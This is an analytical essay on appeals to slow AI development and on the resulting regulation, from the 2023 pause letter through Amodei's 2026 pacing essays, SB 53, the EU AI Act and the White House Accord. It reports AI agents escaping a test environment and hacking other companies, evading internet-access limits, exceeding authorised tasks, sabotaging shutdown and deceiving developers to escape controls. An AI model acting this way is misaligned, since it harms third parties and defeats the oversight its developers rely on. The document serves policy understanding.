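In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, was among the first hundreds to sign, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company that month, was another early signatory. The organisers explained in the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw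 products already on sale. No leading laboratory announced a pause.

In May 2023, hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. The organisers noted in *Statement on AI Extinction* that Meta's executives had not signed.

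The third appeal, in October 2025, concerned *superintelligence*, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, signatories wanted nobody to develop it without "broad scientific consensus" that this would be safe and "strong public buy-in". The institute soon counted almost 65,000 names, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and eight Nobel laureates. Some researchers at the leading laboratories signed, but the laboratories' heads did not.

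On 28 July 2026, employees of AI laboratories published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, and Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included senior executives. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines *pacing* as controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built. The employees said the world lacked the tools to do this and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown.

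Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September and argued that companies should slow down now.

| Appeal | Who made it | Who was to act | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Mostly academics, engineers and entrepreneurs outside the leading laboratories | AI laboratories, or else governments | Six months without training stronger models |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Scientists and the heads of three laboratories | Nobody in particular | Treat the risk as a global priority |
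| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, public figures and members of the public | Nobody named, though only governments could do it | A ban until two conditions are met |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of the laboratories | The US government | Tools for slowing down, if this becomes necessary |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 | The head of Anthropic | Companies, democratic governments, then all governments | Outside evaluators inside each company, then agreed limits on pace |

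Until 2026, the heads of the laboratories signed only the appeal that required nothing of them.

### Why the developers joined in

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had set up their companies partly because they feared what others might build, but they had not previously asked for limits on how fast they themselves could work.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since the summer. Second, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI *agents*, programs that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, when the agents left their test environment and broke into other companies' systems. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.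 Anthropic had seen similar, less severe incidents.

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He had a point, since nobody in 2023 could have examined the kind of agents that caused trouble in 2026. But "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 open letter, had proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the time to agree on shared safety rules that outsiders would audit, and Amodei's own first step in 2026 was to let in outside evaluators. The companies would have had less to lose by agreeing to outside scrutiny three years earlier, as Collingridge would have predicted.

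Developers also had early evidence that outsiders lacked. Anthropic could see how much of its own code its models were writing, and its staff issued a warning on 4 June, weeks before the OpenAI incident. The company wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) overstates this request.

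Competition explains why people inside the companies asked the government for help when they could have slowed down by themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its title. Suppose two companies each score their own outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

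A company scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing down together. A 2-point fine would make racing the worse choice, but only if the company expects inspectors to catch it more than half the time. At exactly half, the expected fine is 1 point, which cancels the advantage of racing. Amodei put evaluators first because there is little point in making an agreement without someone inside each company who can tell whether the company is keeping it.

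The numbers are invented, and the 4 for racing alone may be too high. If racing alone is likely to end in disaster for the winner too, it should score less than 3. Each company would then slow down if it trusted the other to do the same, so the obstacle would be mistrust rather than the temptation to race alone.

The companies may also be breaking competition law if they privately agree to hold back their products. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI nevertheless urged the laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing.

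Altman promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk agreed with Amodei but expected research to continue, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but do little about Amodei's first concern, because a model can still help build its successor when the public cannot use it.

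### Present harms and the charge of hype

The first footnote of the pause letter cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models. The four replied within days that the letter focused on the wrong dangers. In their view, the harm came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the public with synthetic text. They said talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the software could do and drew attention away from the people responsible for it. They wanted laws on transparency and accountability.

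Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) found experimental support for his view in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed different headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about extinction became no less worried about bias or misinformation, and participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. However, the experiments tested public opinion, and the results may not apply to legislators, who have limited time.

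Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, had described another problem in 2021, when he coined the term *criti-hype* for criticism that takes a company's boasts about its product at face value and turns them into a warning. Such criticism helps sell the product, because a machine that could destroy the world sounds very powerful. When the company itself issues the warning, people have more reason to suspect marketing. Quartz wrote that an earlier Amodei essay also "reads as a positioning statement", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

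A signatory of the 2025 statement replied in Asia Times that superintelligence is more than hype because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build it. That reply is weak because investors have put large sums into things that did not work. A better test is whether the person giving the warning makes a sacrifice that outsiders can check. The extinction statement required little sacrifice. Letting evaluators work inside the company requires more, and they can report what they find. The July incident is also hard to see as advertising, because the agents attacked other businesses and OpenAI had to admit it.

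None of this shows that the companies' warnings are disinterested. A company can sincerely fear its product and still prefer rules that suit it.

### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader case against emergency measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. They expected AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, giving people time to find and correct problems. They also argued that people can control a machine that lacks perfect values. Engineers already limit what a system can access, monitor it, and install cut-offs that work even if it misbehaves. In their view, trying to restrict AI to a few licensed developers would concentrate power and leave society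 more fragile.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption applies poorly to the companies that make AI. Those companies don't have to rebuild a factory to adopt a new model, and they immediately use it to help develop the next one. The July agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had adopted them. But the incident also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice, because better isolation and monitoring might have prevented it, and neither requires a theory of machine values.

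Yann LeCun rejected the premise of the warnings. In 2023 he argued that it was premature to discuss making superhuman AI safe when nobody had a basic design for a machine as intelligent as a dog. He has since left Meta to start a company pursuing a different approach, and in September 2026 he told the French magazine *Alliancy* that language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence may prohibit something nobody is close to building. His objection is much less relevant to Amodei's proposal, because agents do not need human-level intelligence to break into a company's computers.

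### The fear of losing a race

Governments have mostly resisted a slowdown for another reason, which is competition between countries. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which saw the proposal as a plan to hold China back and preserve American dominance.

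The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft, so that democracies could slow down without losing their lead.

Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two for safety work. Yet in a second essay that November, he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A two-year slowdown would use up the whole lead unless chip restrictions slowed China by a similar amount or China agreed to slow down as well. Amodei listed global coordination last and called it hard to achieve, but given his figures, a long slowdown seems to depend on it. In a small first step, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting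 AI incidents to each other.

### What companies promised

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, offered an alternative to a pause with a fixed date. *Coordinated Pausing* proceeds in five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses some of its work.
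3. It notifies the other developers, who pause similar work.
4. They study the danger and prepare safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The scheme avoids arguments about when a pause should start, but it relies on tests to detect the danger, and a model capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would pass them.

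Sixteen companies made a weaker version of this promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them. The companies chose their own thresholds and faced no penalty for changing them or for breaking the promise.

Anthropic had made a similar promise in its 2023 policy, saying it would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is the reasoning in the table of scores above, and it shows how little people can rely on a company's promise once keeping it would hurt the business. Google had similarly withdrawn its promise about weapons a year earlier.

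### SB 1047 and SB 53

California tried to make such promises binding. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train and requiring more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model and every copy under the developer's control. The state could have sued a developer whose negligence led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The earlier warnings' influence on the bill is well documented, because a sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it.

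Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Musk supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After it was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

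The shutdown requirement was reasonable but would have helped only if somebody knew when to use it, a point Norbert Wiener had made about switches in 1960. In July 2026 OpenAI could have stopped its agents, which ran on its own systems. But according to its technical report, the company did not learn until about a week after the attack began that the agents were probably responsible.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report shaped a second bill, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report dangers. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies. The law contains no shutdown requirement and no general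 liability for disasters.

In California, developers must report some incidents in which a model deceives them to escape their controls. A decade earlier, that possibility had appeared mainly in books like Bostrom's. The state still lets developers decide what is safe enough, but it can now punish them for not doing what they said they would do.

### Europe and the International AI Safety Report

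The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers of *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". Its maker must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not these duties.

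A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks they must always assess, including loss of control. Most of the large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Meta still has to obey the law but must show in another way that it does.

The code allows a fairly strict test of whether the old warnings influenced a rule. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted it. He also led the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers. In discussing loss of control, the report cites Turing, Wiener and Good as early sources of the concern.

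The report cites the early texts and treats its own subject as a continuation of them, but it is much less certain that they affected its conclusions. Its findings come from recent experiments and from experts who disagree about how likely loss of control is. Researchers could record that a model sabotaged its own shutdown without having read Wiener. The report also makes no recommendations, so it is not itself a rule. Bengio's link to the code is stronger, because he signed both of the 2023 appeals and then helped to write the code. Turing, Wiener and Good had a documented but indirect influence, through researchers who read them and later advised governments.

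The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Joy worried about the first and Good about the second, but the preamble cites no one for these hazards, so the only link to their warnings here is a resemblance.

### What stopped work in 2026

Three years of appeals had not led any leading developer to announce a general pause in training. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed work at least five times.

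| Company | What it stopped | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The July incident |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Incidents in tests of its own models |
| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Further incidents |
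| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, until at least January | Precaution |

The first three followed incidents. Axios reported that Altman told an interviewer the July break-in was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Accounts of the September pause differ. OpenAI attributed it in its report to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer.

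According to Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, the model OpenAI shelved did not reliably stay within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI found this in its own tests, before customers had the model, so the case falls somewhere between an incident and a warning. Shelving the release was roughly what Alaga and Schuett had proposed, except that no other company had to stop.

Only Anthropic's delay looks like a response to a warning. The company wanted time to improve the new model's security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to Freedom Bunker. But two months earlier he had cited the July incident as one of his reasons for slowing down. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and the November delay was voluntary.

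The earlier warnings may still have affected how the companies reacted. By 2026 both had written policies on dangerous capabilities and staff who studied loss of control, which many companies would not have had. But the timing suggests that incidents, rather than arguments, persuaded managers to stop work. Brown and Duguid had said that societies learn from accidents, and this was possible in 2026 because the accidents were small, whereas Joy had worried about large ones.

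### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
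2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others.

The phrase about hacking is the clearest trace of the summer's events in any official text. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that it came after three of the signatories disclosed incidents.

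The accord creates no legal duty, although the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor and no set method of testing. An auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed would pass.

The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei saw some progress in the accord because its outside auditors resemble the embedded evaluators he had proposed. But an evaluator with an employee's access could learn much more than an auditor who reads what the company provides.

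### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. He still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, his plan would let the government block a model that failed independent tests.

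Under the speed limit, a company that trained a more powerful model would have to wait 60 to 90 days, while people studied the model, before using it to develop the next one. Amodei compared this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A 90-day wait after every model would limit the kind of runaway that Good described, in which later generations might be only days apart. A chain in which each machine designs its successor could not exceed about four generations a year, however clever the machines became, and people would have at least three months with each one. Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. Amodei is asking Congress to require a much longer wait of everyone than his own company has adopted.

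One weakness of the rule is that the older models could keep working during the wait. Somebody would also have to decide which models count as more powerful, and find out whether a company has secretly started using a new one. The embedded evaluators would have to do much of this.

Some critics thought the plan far too timid. Representative Greg Casar said Congress must ban "AI too powerful for humans to control" and pointed to a bill that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubted Amodei's long-standing claim that a careful company at the front of the race pulls the others towards safety, because such a company also makes them race harder. Others worried about the regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei said a great deal about aligning machines but nothing about aligning the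 officials who would control them. He also thought the rules would protect companies that could afford lawyers. Amodei's limits would apply only to the most advanced developers, so they would not burden small firms directly, but they could make it harder for those firms to grow large.

In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google had released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The employees had described this competitive pressure in July.

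The new Congress also had other proposals to consider. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommended a committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research. The White House had proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework could displace SB 53 without a comparable replacement.

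The accord was still voluntary in early December. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027 and may find some Republican support for binding rules, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But Trump has opposed anything that might hold the industry back, and if he vetoes a bill, its supporters will need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.
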